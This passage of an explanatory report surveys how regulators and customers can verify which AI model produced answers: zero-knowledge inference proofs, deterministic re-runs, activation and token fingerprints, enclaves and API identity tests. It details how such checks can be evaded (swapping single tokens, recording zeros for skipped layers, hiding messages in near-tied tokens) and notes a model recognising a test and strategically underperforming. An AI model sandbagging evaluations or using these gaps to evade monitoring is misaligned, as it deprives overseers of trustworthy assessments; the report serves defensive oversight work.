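Song's FlashProve-Next does not change the serving software and proves facts about the floating-point run. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to limits on the rounding error each kind of operation may produce. While the model answers, added software records the inputs and outputs of many small blocks of the computation. Afterwards the prover commits to this record, and a hash selects blocks and token choices at random.

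For each selected block, the prover recomputes the result from the inputs the server recorded and used, and shows that the recorded output lies within the permitted rounding error. Starting each block from these inputs keeps errors from building up from block to block. In tests on five models, no honest result fell outside the limits across 1.85 million blocks of matrix work and 1.96 million rows of other operations. If a chip broke its rounding limits, honest proofs would fail, but cheating would not get easier.

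The selected items come from three pools: computation on the input, computation on the generated text, and the choice of each token. Separate pools stop a provider from using a long prompt to hide bad work on the reply. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, writing the reply takes only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a model that needs less computation for the whole reply and still do the other 95% of the work properly.

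By default, Song sets out to catch a provider if at least half of any pool is bad. By the usual sampling formula, k random picks then all miss with probability at most (1/2)^k. Twenty picks would bring this below one in a million, which would be plenty if an auditor chose them and allowed one attempt. Here, though, the provider gets its picks from a hash and can keep trying. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service, or about 18 quintillion, and wants the chance that any false proof ever passes to stay below 2^−40, about one in a trillion. Half of that allowance goes to other possible failures, such as a collision between hashes, which leaves 2^−41 for unlucky picks. So k must satisfy

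2^64 × (1/2)^k ≤ 2^−41

and the smallest k that does is 64 + 41 = 105. Three pools make 315 picks. If someone other than the provider supplies the random seed, Song allows for only about a billion attempts and accepts a total risk of one in a million, and 51 picks per pool are enough.

Catching smaller amounts of cheating takes more picks, and the cost of proving grows almost in proportion.

| Bad share the proof must catch | Picks per pool | Picks in total | Proving cost |
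|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6× |

By the same formula, a threshold of 1% would take about 7,200 picks per pool. For a reply of a few hundred tokens, checking every token would be simpler.

### Below the threshold

Song warns that at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. The theorem does not rule this out, but the picks are a stronger check than the theorem guarantees. A single bad pick spoils a proof, so a provider with 49% bad work would almost certainly fail even after 2^64 attempts.

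The protection weakens as the bad share shrinks. At 10%, about one attempt in 64,000 gets past the 105 picks in a pool, and a provider can make that many attempts with little computation by changing a random value and hashing again. If it replaces one token in a 500-token reply, its first attempt succeeds about 81% of the time. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The design is meant to catch providers that save money, and replacing one token saves nothing. This is a serious gap for a safety regulator because a single word can reverse an instruction.

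Some cheats that save more computation can also go undetected. Song found that a cheater could save 38% of the computation by skipping half of a model's layers and recording zeros as the inputs to the missing blocks. Nearly every check still passed, because zero times any weight is zero. Song fixed this by also counting a block as bad when a block it depends on, up to three steps back, is bad. A more elaborate version of the trick still works. Song estimates that it could avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4% counts as bad, though nobody has measured how it would affect the quality of the answers. Song sets this aside as exotic, since the only reason to build it would be to fool this particular proof system. That is reasonable if the concern is a provider cutting costs, but not if it is an adversarial developer.

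FlashProve-Next is also much less mature than FlashProve. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes about 450 seconds of GPU time, even with the smaller number of picks. Song has run the 4-billion-parameter version only in a reduced development setting. The argument that the newest version of the prover keeps the weights secret is still incomplete.

### Proving a test score

A developer that can prove a single answer can also prove its model's score on a whole test. Tobin South and colleagues described the method in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no live exchange. The developer runs the model on a public set of questions, proves each answer, and publishes the proofs with the score. A reader can then confirm that some fixed set of secret weights produced that score. South and colleagues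 demonstrated this on models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could generate the proofs for a test of 1,000 short questions in about two and a half hours. The proofs would total about 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take under five hours. This is already practical for a multiple-choice test, and the default setting suits such a test because each answer can be a single token.

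M's test is harder to prove. Tests of hacking skill usually have the model use tools over many steps, and one session can run far beyond 1,024 tokens. The developer would have to prove many windows or wait for systems that handle longer ones (Solberg has reached 16,384 tokens). The proof also wouldn't show that the tools' replies were genuine, so a developer that wants a low score could send M false error messages.

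The developer could also try many prompts in private and submit proofs only for the one that made M look least capable. A regulator can prevent some of this by choosing the questions and prompts itself. If it chooses them after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can't adjust M to fit them.

### Linking the tested M to the served M

Suppose the developer proves that M's test answers came from the model it committed to, and customers' answers later come with proofs against the same commitment. The regulator can then verify that the same model gave both sets of answers without trusting the developer or the host. Constantin reports that Anthropic has this use in mind for independent evaluators.

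A regulator could require proofs for only a sample of answers. Proving an answer costs 72 to 94 times as much as serving it, so proving one request in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the GPU bill. FlashProve works on stored replies, so the regulator could draw its sample after the host has committed to its records. With the default setting, though, each proof would confirm only one token of the chosen reply.

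A proof that the weights are unchanged won't reveal a new hidden prompt or sampling rule. Song's commitment includes both, so it is more useful here than a commitment to the weights alone. A separate filter that screens requests to M would need its own commitment and proofs.

These proofs also don't show that the committed weights are good ones, and Song places backdoors in the committed model outside the scope of verifiable inference. The regulator would still need capable testers to choose the tasks and try hard to make M succeed at them.

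## Checking results by running them again

A regulator with its own copy of M could check an answer without a cryptographic proof by running the same prompt on its own machines and comparing its answer with the host's. This takes far less computing than a proof, but an honest host can fail the comparison because the same weights and prompt often produce different text on different runs.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

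Some of the variation comes from the random sampling of tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. The text still sometimes varies at temperature zero, even though the model then always takes its highest-scoring token, which in theory should make the text identical every time.

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. An extreme case is 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20, which equals 0 if the computer calculates from left to right but 0.1 if it starts with the two large numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* uses this example and also adds eight numbers in many random orders, getting 102 different totals.

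When a language model gives different answers to the same request, Thinking Machines Lab found that the cause is usually a change in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up the additions differently for a small batch than for a large one, which can change the result. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so other users' traffic can affect an answer even though no information passes between the requests. Engineers often attribute the differences to the GPU, which does thousands of operations at once and may finish them in a varying order. The lab found that this is rarely the cause in language models, since a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

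To see how much this matters, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the texts differed more from there.

### Making the runs identical

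One remedy is to write software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such software, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version in SGLang, another program for serving models, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

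The slowdown can be much larger for big models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that vLLM's version of this mode cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. The paper's own system keeps the ordinary fast software but makes every batch the same size. It reads each prompt separately, then writes the replies in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. This raised output by 15% to 324% over vLLM's deterministic mode. When there are few real requests, most of the computation goes to dummies, so the method suits a regulator re-running a large test better than a chat service with little traffic.

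Zhao and colleagues checked only eight tokens per prompt, far fewer than it took before the Feynman answers diverged. But they also compared the model's exact probabilities, which would have revealed a difference before any word changed. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and proves that results are identical under stated conditions for a single deployment.

These methods assume that the hardware and software stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) relaxes this assumption a little with software that gives identical results however many GPUs share the model. A host that moves to a different type of chip can still get different results.

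### Recording the conditions instead

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) identifies what someone would have to know to repeat the rounding of unmodified serving software: the type of chip, the exact weights as deployed, how the GPUs divide the work, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, ordinary serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results, except for some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, where the software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

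The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the host. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers from part of a 4-billion-parameter model. The program is slow, but the verifier can check a random sample. If it checks 3,200 sequences a day, it has a 96% chance, by the usual sampling formula, of catching a host that misreports one record in 1,000. For sequences of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the arithmetic alone would keep about three server CPUs busy, and imitating the GPU's rounding would raise that to 30 or more. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading ones.

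Exact matching matters most against an adversarial developer. If the verifier accepts small differences, the developer can hide messages in the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, or add secret requests to a batch. Requiring an exact match can expose the extra requests, because they change the batch size, which changes the rounding. Cankaya therefore treats rounding errors as a fingerprint of the host's setup.

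The fingerprint doesn't always reveal secret work. In the same experiments, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so a host could declare 32 requests and replace ten of them with secret work of the same size. The verifier would notice only if it received the whole batch and re-ran all of it. With prompts above about 4,000 tokens, even the number of requests stopped affecting how the model processed the prompts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 runs on software designed so that the batch size never affects the output. This makes its answers easier to reproduce but removes the fingerprint, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require developers to use software that leaves one.

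### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Few customers can make a host record its batch sizes, and many want to compare hosts that use different chips. Several groups have designed checks for these customers that allow small differences between results.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. After every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values from the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. To save space, it stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This uses 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with about 262 kilobytes for the raw activations.

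The verifier needs the weights, the prompt and the finished reply. It feeds the whole text through the model in one pass, extracts the same values, and accepts the reply if the differences stay below fixed limits. Reading a finished text is faster than writing it because the GPU can work on all the tokens together. Ong and colleagues say it can be up to 100 times faster, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says three to five times is common. A regulator planning its budget should probably use the lower estimate.

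TOPLOC made no errors in tests on thousands of replies. It accepted replies from the claimed model even when the host and verifier used different GPUs, and rejected replies from other models. It also detected when hosts had secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos. But it had only a small margin for telling 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed limits miss subtle changes such as quantization.

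A more basic problem is that the fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A host could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the real model over the finished text to collect a genuine fingerprint, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. This would work even for a reply that a person typed. Having to run the large model once reduces how much money a host can save this way, but it does little to hinder an adversarial developer that wants to change what M tells people.

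### Checking the choice of each token

Karvonen and colleagues address this by fixing the random numbers. In the usual method of sampling, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers, so a verifier that knows the seed can work out almost exactly which token the host should have picked.

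Suppose M scores "Queens" at 5.0 and "New" at 4.8, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so an honest host writes "New". If the reply contains "Queens" instead, there is a gap of 0.4 between its total and the highest one. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.004 but is unlikely to explain one this large. Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

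The host stores nothing beyond the text and the seed. The verifier needs the weights, prompt, seed and sampling method, and has to run the model once over the text. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 on a scale that considers only false-alarm rates below 1%. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

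The results were weaker when the verifier had to allow for several honest setups. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this. A safety regulator would want this weighting anyway, because a host that changes a single word barely moves an average over 5,000 tokens.

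A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, as TOPLOC does, but compresses them into a few random combinations of their values. It doesn't need the seed and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit working memory on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.6. In the hardest case, with different GPUs on each side, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC about 32. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model produced the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

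Customers can already use Token-DiFR on open models by asking for answers at temperature zero, which needs no seed. This would expose an honest mistake, such as feeding the model text in the wrong format. But a dishonest host could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require the user to run the model. The user hides three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt, and the host runs the model on the prompt without being able to read it. The user then compares the model's scores for the hidden tokens with a list that a trusted party prepared in advance. Rounding changed these scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471, so the effects of rounding and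 further training are easy to distinguish.

The method requires public weights and computation on encrypted prompts, which is slow. Pal and colleagues also point out that a host that leaves out one random token will usually pass, because that token is unlikely to be a test token. By the same reasoning, a host that processed only half of a long prompt would still pass about one time in eight.

### Spot checks when the weights are secret

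M's developer won't give customers M's weights. For this case, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, which uses a secure enclave on the provider's premises to do the re-running. It is meant for a customer who pays for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the customer's own data. The customer never sees the result and can't tell whether the provider did all the training or used all the data.

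An enclave usually has too little memory for a whole large model, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks. Each block covers a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The provider trains the model on ordinary GPUs, saving the numbers that pass between blocks and sending the customer their hashes. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. The enclave loads each one, checks the saved numbers against the hashes, repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree. The customer needs to keep only the hashes and its own data.

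The recording added 11% to 36% to the training time of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, which would add up quickly in a long run. The enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes to check one block.

Spot checks are more likely to catch cheating that touches more blocks. In one configuration, checking 5% of the blocks gave a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training. Checking 20% gave an 87% chance of catching one that swapped the whole model at a single step. For a provider that altered a tenth of the parameters at one step, even checking half the blocks gave only a 50% chance. Choosing the blocks carefully can help. When a tenth of the training examples were malicious, checking a random 20% of all blocks caught the problem 36% of the time, but checking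 10% of the blocks that take in data caught it 98% of the time.

The enclave's processor rounds differently from the GPUs, so it has to accept small differences too. This seems safe for fine-tuning, because the changes to the weights that did real damage were far larger than the rounding errors. Checking M's everyday answers is harder because, in the 16-bit format hosts commonly use, rounding errors were large enough to hide a deliberate change to the activations that altered the answer. Jin and colleagues doubt that a provider could compute such a change while the user waits, but they don't rely on this and call for at least 32-bit arithmetic, which doubles the memory for every number. An enclave that imitated the GPU's rounding exactly, as Cankaya's program does, might avoid the problem, but nobody has yet combined the two.

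### Settling a dispute between servers

A regulator that can't run M may be able to get several organizations to run it. If they all report the same result, the regulator accepts it. If the results differ, the regulator could take a majority vote, which requires most of the organizations to be honest, or use refereed delegation, which requires only one honest organization.

Suppose two servers each run the same million-step computation and report different results. They started from the same inputs, so there must be a first step where their records differ. A referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they don't, it comes earlier. About 20 rounds of halving are enough to find it. The referee then runs that one step itself to see which server was wrong. An honest server always wins such a dispute, no matter how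 many dishonest servers it faces. But if all the servers collude to report the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it.

*Verde* (2025) adapts this to neural networks. It narrows the dispute first to one step of training or inference, then to a single operation within that step. Two honest servers with different chips could round differently and so disagree, so *Verde* includes a library of operations that give identical results across hardware. The total computation is at least twice the original, since two servers each do all the work, but less than ten times the original.

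This could suit a regulator that doubts its own auditors. The regulator could accept M's test score if two rival firms re-ran the test and agreed, as long as it was confident that at least one of them was not colluding with the developer. Each firm would need a copy of M's weights, and the developer may well object to sharing even one.

### Repeating an evaluation

A test score depends on much more than the weights. To reproduce the score for M's hacking skill, the regulator would need the developer to fix and disclose at least the following.

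| What to fix | Why it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Weights | A later checkpoint or a quantized copy is a different model |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) | It can tell M to refuse, or to give up early |
| Tools | Some tasks are impossible without the right software, and live websites change |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and length limits determine which possible answer M gives |
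| Number of attempts | More tries give more chances to succeed |
| Grader | A stricter rule, or another model as judge, can score the same answers differently |
| Test items | Dropping or rewording tasks can make the test easier or harder |

If the grader is itself a language model, the batch problem arises a second time when it marks the answers.

Scores can vary widely even when nobody changes any of these on purpose. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Atıl and others, who ran hosted models repeatedly with settings that should have given identical answers. The gap between the best and worst possible scores from these runs was as large as 70%. This is an extreme case, but it arose without any cheating.

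The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the hacking test has 50 tasks and M has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. With one attempt per task, M solves about 5. With ten, its chance on each task is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and it solves about 33. If the limit is 20, M passes with one attempt per task but fails with ten, and a determined attacker would presumably try more than once.

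A regulator can rerun a test in two ways. In a replay, it takes the developer's record, including the seeds and the tools' responses, and checks that M would have produced each token. In a fresh run, it starts the test again with new seeds and working tools. A replay shows whether the record is genuine, but the developer might have picked that record from many. Suppose M normally solves about five tasks in the 50-task test. If the developer runs the test 20 times in private, with one attempt per task, there is about an even chance that M solves at most one task in at least one of those runs. The developer could submit that run and it would replay perfectly, but a few fresh runs would show M's normal score.

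In a fresh run the regulator also operates the tools, so the developer can't send M false error messages. The regulator should choose the seeds too, to stop the developer from searching for one that gives the result it wants.

### Reproducing a misleading score

A score may be too low even if the regulator can reproduce it exactly. If the developer's prompt doesn't explain how to use the tools, M might fail every task, and anyone who repeats the test with that prompt will also get a score of zero.

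The same goes for a model that recognizes the test and holds back. It will probably recognize the test again, and if inference is deterministic, it will respond in exactly the same way. So a low score that is consistent across runs is no evidence against the strategic underperformance that Brundage and colleagues expect from more capable systems.

Being able to run M lets the regulator do more than confirm one number. It can rewrite the prompt, allow more attempts, add tools, train M further on similar tasks, or disguise the test as ordinary work. If the score jumps, the original was too low. If nothing raises it, the regulator has more reason to believe the original score, though it may have missed the right approach.

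### Who can run the model again

When the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power, owned or rented, can do all of this. For closed models, Karvonen and colleagues say that their method does not let outsiders check the provider.

The provider can still check its own results by rerunning them, which could be very useful if the developer is mistaken rather than lying. One of the faults behind Claude's bad answers in 2025 kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Comparing a sample of replies with the output of a reference copy of the model would probably have revealed the fault much sooner than users' complaints did.

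Anyone else needs either access to the weights or a machine that both sides trust. A developer might let an auditor re-run M on its premises, on hardware the auditor has inspected. AFTUNE's enclave is another option, if both sides trust the company that made the chip. Cankaya writes about agreements between rival countries, where imitating GPUs on ordinary CPUs would let inspectors bring computers from a supplier they trust. But M's weights would have to go onto those computers, and the developer would want to be certain that they were never copied off them. And the inspectors could check only the work the host had recorded, unless separate equipment copied the traffic in and out of the data center.

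Ordinary customers of a closed model have none of these options and can judge which model they are using only from its answers.

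## Telling which model is behind an API from its answers

Customers reach most commercial models through an API, which lets their software send a prompt and receive text. Several groups have built statistical tests that check which model is behind an API using only its answers. The tests work well when the company hosting the model has swapped in a very different one, but poorly when the difference is small or affects only some requests.

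### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put questions such as "Who developed you?" to several open models, 500 times each. The models could give a family name and a developer (Gemma and Google DeepMind, for instance), but they were right less than 5% of the time about their size or numerical precision, which are what a host would change to save money. On those questions, their answers were often refusals or invented figures.

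Even when a model names itself correctly, its answer doesn't prove which model is behind the API. A model's statements about itself come from its training and its system prompt, and the host controls the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues used the system prompt to tell three other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models mostly repeated the claim.

Checking for identical text doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models at temperature zero, and no answers matched exactly, probably because of rounding.

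### Comparing two sets of answers

A few hundred answers from an API can reveal a lot about which model is behind it, though a single answer reveals little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a statistical two-sample test. The tester collects answers from the API and from a trusted reference copy, using the same prompts and settings, then checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. For an open model such as Meta's Llama, the reference copy is the published weights running on the tester's own machine.

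Such a test can flag an honest host or miss a real substitution. The tester sets the rate of false alarms in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is the share of real substitutions it then catches.

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so counting exact duplicates is no use with so few samples. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The bank opened in London" and "The bank began in London" agree at four positions out of five. For each prompt, the tester averages this similarity over pairs of API answers (call the average A), over pairs of reference answers (R), and over pairs with one answer from each (X). The distance between the two sources is

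A + R − 2X

If both sources run the same model, the mixed pairs are about as similar as the other pairs, and the distance is close to zero. If A is 0.40, R is 0.42 and X is 0.35, the distance is 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and recompute the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance of 0.12 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

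Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. Some were quantized, and others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia, and the researchers collected an average of ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts were unrelated to it. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of the swaps between some close relatives in the Llama family. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, which matters less because 16 bits is a commonly accepted format.

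### Ranking each answer

Customers seldom send the same prompt ten times, so a suspicious host might notice a tester who does. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt to the API only once, using prompts that people had typed to ChatGPT. The tester runs each prompt 100 times on their own reference copy of the model instead.

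The tester then scores each answer by how unusual its words are. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the tester records the rank of the actual token. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and more unusual answers score higher.

Here is a small example with ten reference answers instead of 100. Suppose that the prompt asks for a sentence about Lisbon and the reference answers score

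0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1

The API's answer scores 0.8, and eight of the ten reference scores are lower, so its rank is 8/10, or 0.8. If it had scored 0.2, one reference score would have been lower and two would have been tied. The tester would then have counted the one lower score plus a random fraction of the two ties, giving a rank between 0.1 and 0.3.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A single rank of 0.8 is therefore uninformative, but over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose that five prompts give ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. With ten reference answers and no ties, there are 11 possible ranks, and five of them are 0.6 or higher. An honest host would therefore produce five ranks that high only (5/11)^5 of the time, or about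 2%.

Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the sorted ranks with perfectly even ones. For five prompts, the even ranks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the statistic is

1/(12 × 5) + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² ≈ 0.57

If the host is honest, the test statistic exceeds about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so a tester who saw a higher value would conclude that the API runs something else. Ranks of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 would give a value of about 0.05, which is no cause for suspicion.

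The full test uses 100 prompts. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the equality test of Gao and colleagues, giving each test 100 API calls. They also let the imaginary host send only some of its traffic to a quantized substitute. The table shows the detection rate averaged over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all. A rate near 5% means the test flags substitution about as often as it raises false alarms.

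| Substitute | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The rank test did much better at detecting hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, averaging 86% to 90%. It is also less easily misled by formatting than the equality test, which compares texts position by position. Hugging Face's service omitted the space at the start of each Mistral answer, and the equality test reported a difference every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it reported a difference 21% of the time.

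### Using token probabilities

Along with each token, some APIs return the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities are much more informative than the token itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They average each candidate token's value over several requests to even out the effects of rounding. They then compare the averages from two dates and use shuffling to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

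The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models, many only slightly changed. Accuracy here is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probability method reached 0.915 and the equality test 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an API every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the probability method and $146 with the equality test.

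Most hosts don't return the probabilities this method needs. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. A host can also make the method more expensive, deliberately or not, by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

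A later method gets most of this sensitivity from the words alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt gets the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights won't alter it. On a tied prompt, rounding decides which token is chosen, so the first token varies between the two when the prompt is repeated. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same first token every time.

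Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. The tester finds them by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping the prompts that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

To check for a change later, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt is still evenly tied, its three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is only about 1 in 1,000. With hourly checks, this method cost $2.20 a year and reached an accuracy of 0.9. The best version of the equality test cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

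### Where the tests fail

Light quantization is hard to detect. In earlier research, classifiers trained on models' writing told different models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to separate 8-bit models from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Ordinary benchmarks were little help either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

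Gao and colleagues found that the equality test had high power against 8-bit models, but Cai and colleagues found that its power stayed below 20% on smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues got results closer to Cai's, although they used fewer API calls than Gao. A tester should probably not count on catching an 8-bit copy of a small model. This hardly matters to most customers, since the copy is nearly as good as what they paid for. A safety regulator might care more, because a general-knowledge score doesn't measure whether the copy still refuses dangerous requests.

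The equality test is less able to detect a substitute model that answers only some of the requests. With larger models, the test could often detect an 8-bit substitute that answered every request, but when the substitute answered only 20% of them, the power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. This happens because the distance A + R − 2X shrinks with the square of the substituted share, so at 20% only 4% of the original distance is left. A larger sample would help, but it would cost more and be easier for the host to notice.

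A host can most easily recognize tests that use public benchmarks or fixed questions, and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use prompts that look like ordinary traffic and so are harder to recognize, but they have not tested their method against a host that knows how it works. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-based method works reliably against a determined adversary, much as the theorems on manipulated audits would suggest.

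### What surveys of commercial services found

Hosts that take no precautions are easier to catch. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all selling Meta's Llama models. To be lenient, they accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version, and they set the false alarm rate at 1%. Even so, 11 of the 31 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

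Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Perplexity's answers varied less than the original's, which a different sampling setting could also cause, so the distance doesn't show that Perplexity used another model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

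Services also change over time. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, whose users might reasonably expect the weights to stay the same. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In 2026, the method based on tied prompts detected eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, though for a different set of endpoints.

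The worst results come from the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, where 11 of the 24 endpoints failed an identity check. The check sends a set of questions and finds the nearest match in a library of known models. In tests on services the researchers set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At that false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 failures were probably real.

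Several of the failures looked like attempts to save money. One reseller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two resellers' versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled the company's cheaper non-reasoning model. Prices did not predict how much worse a reseller's answers would be.

The check is less reliable at identifying the substitute. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small open model. Yet these endpoints scored within 2 to 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B seems very unlikely to do that well, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute may perform about as well as the original on standard tests. Either the resellers mixed several models or the check misidentified the substitute.

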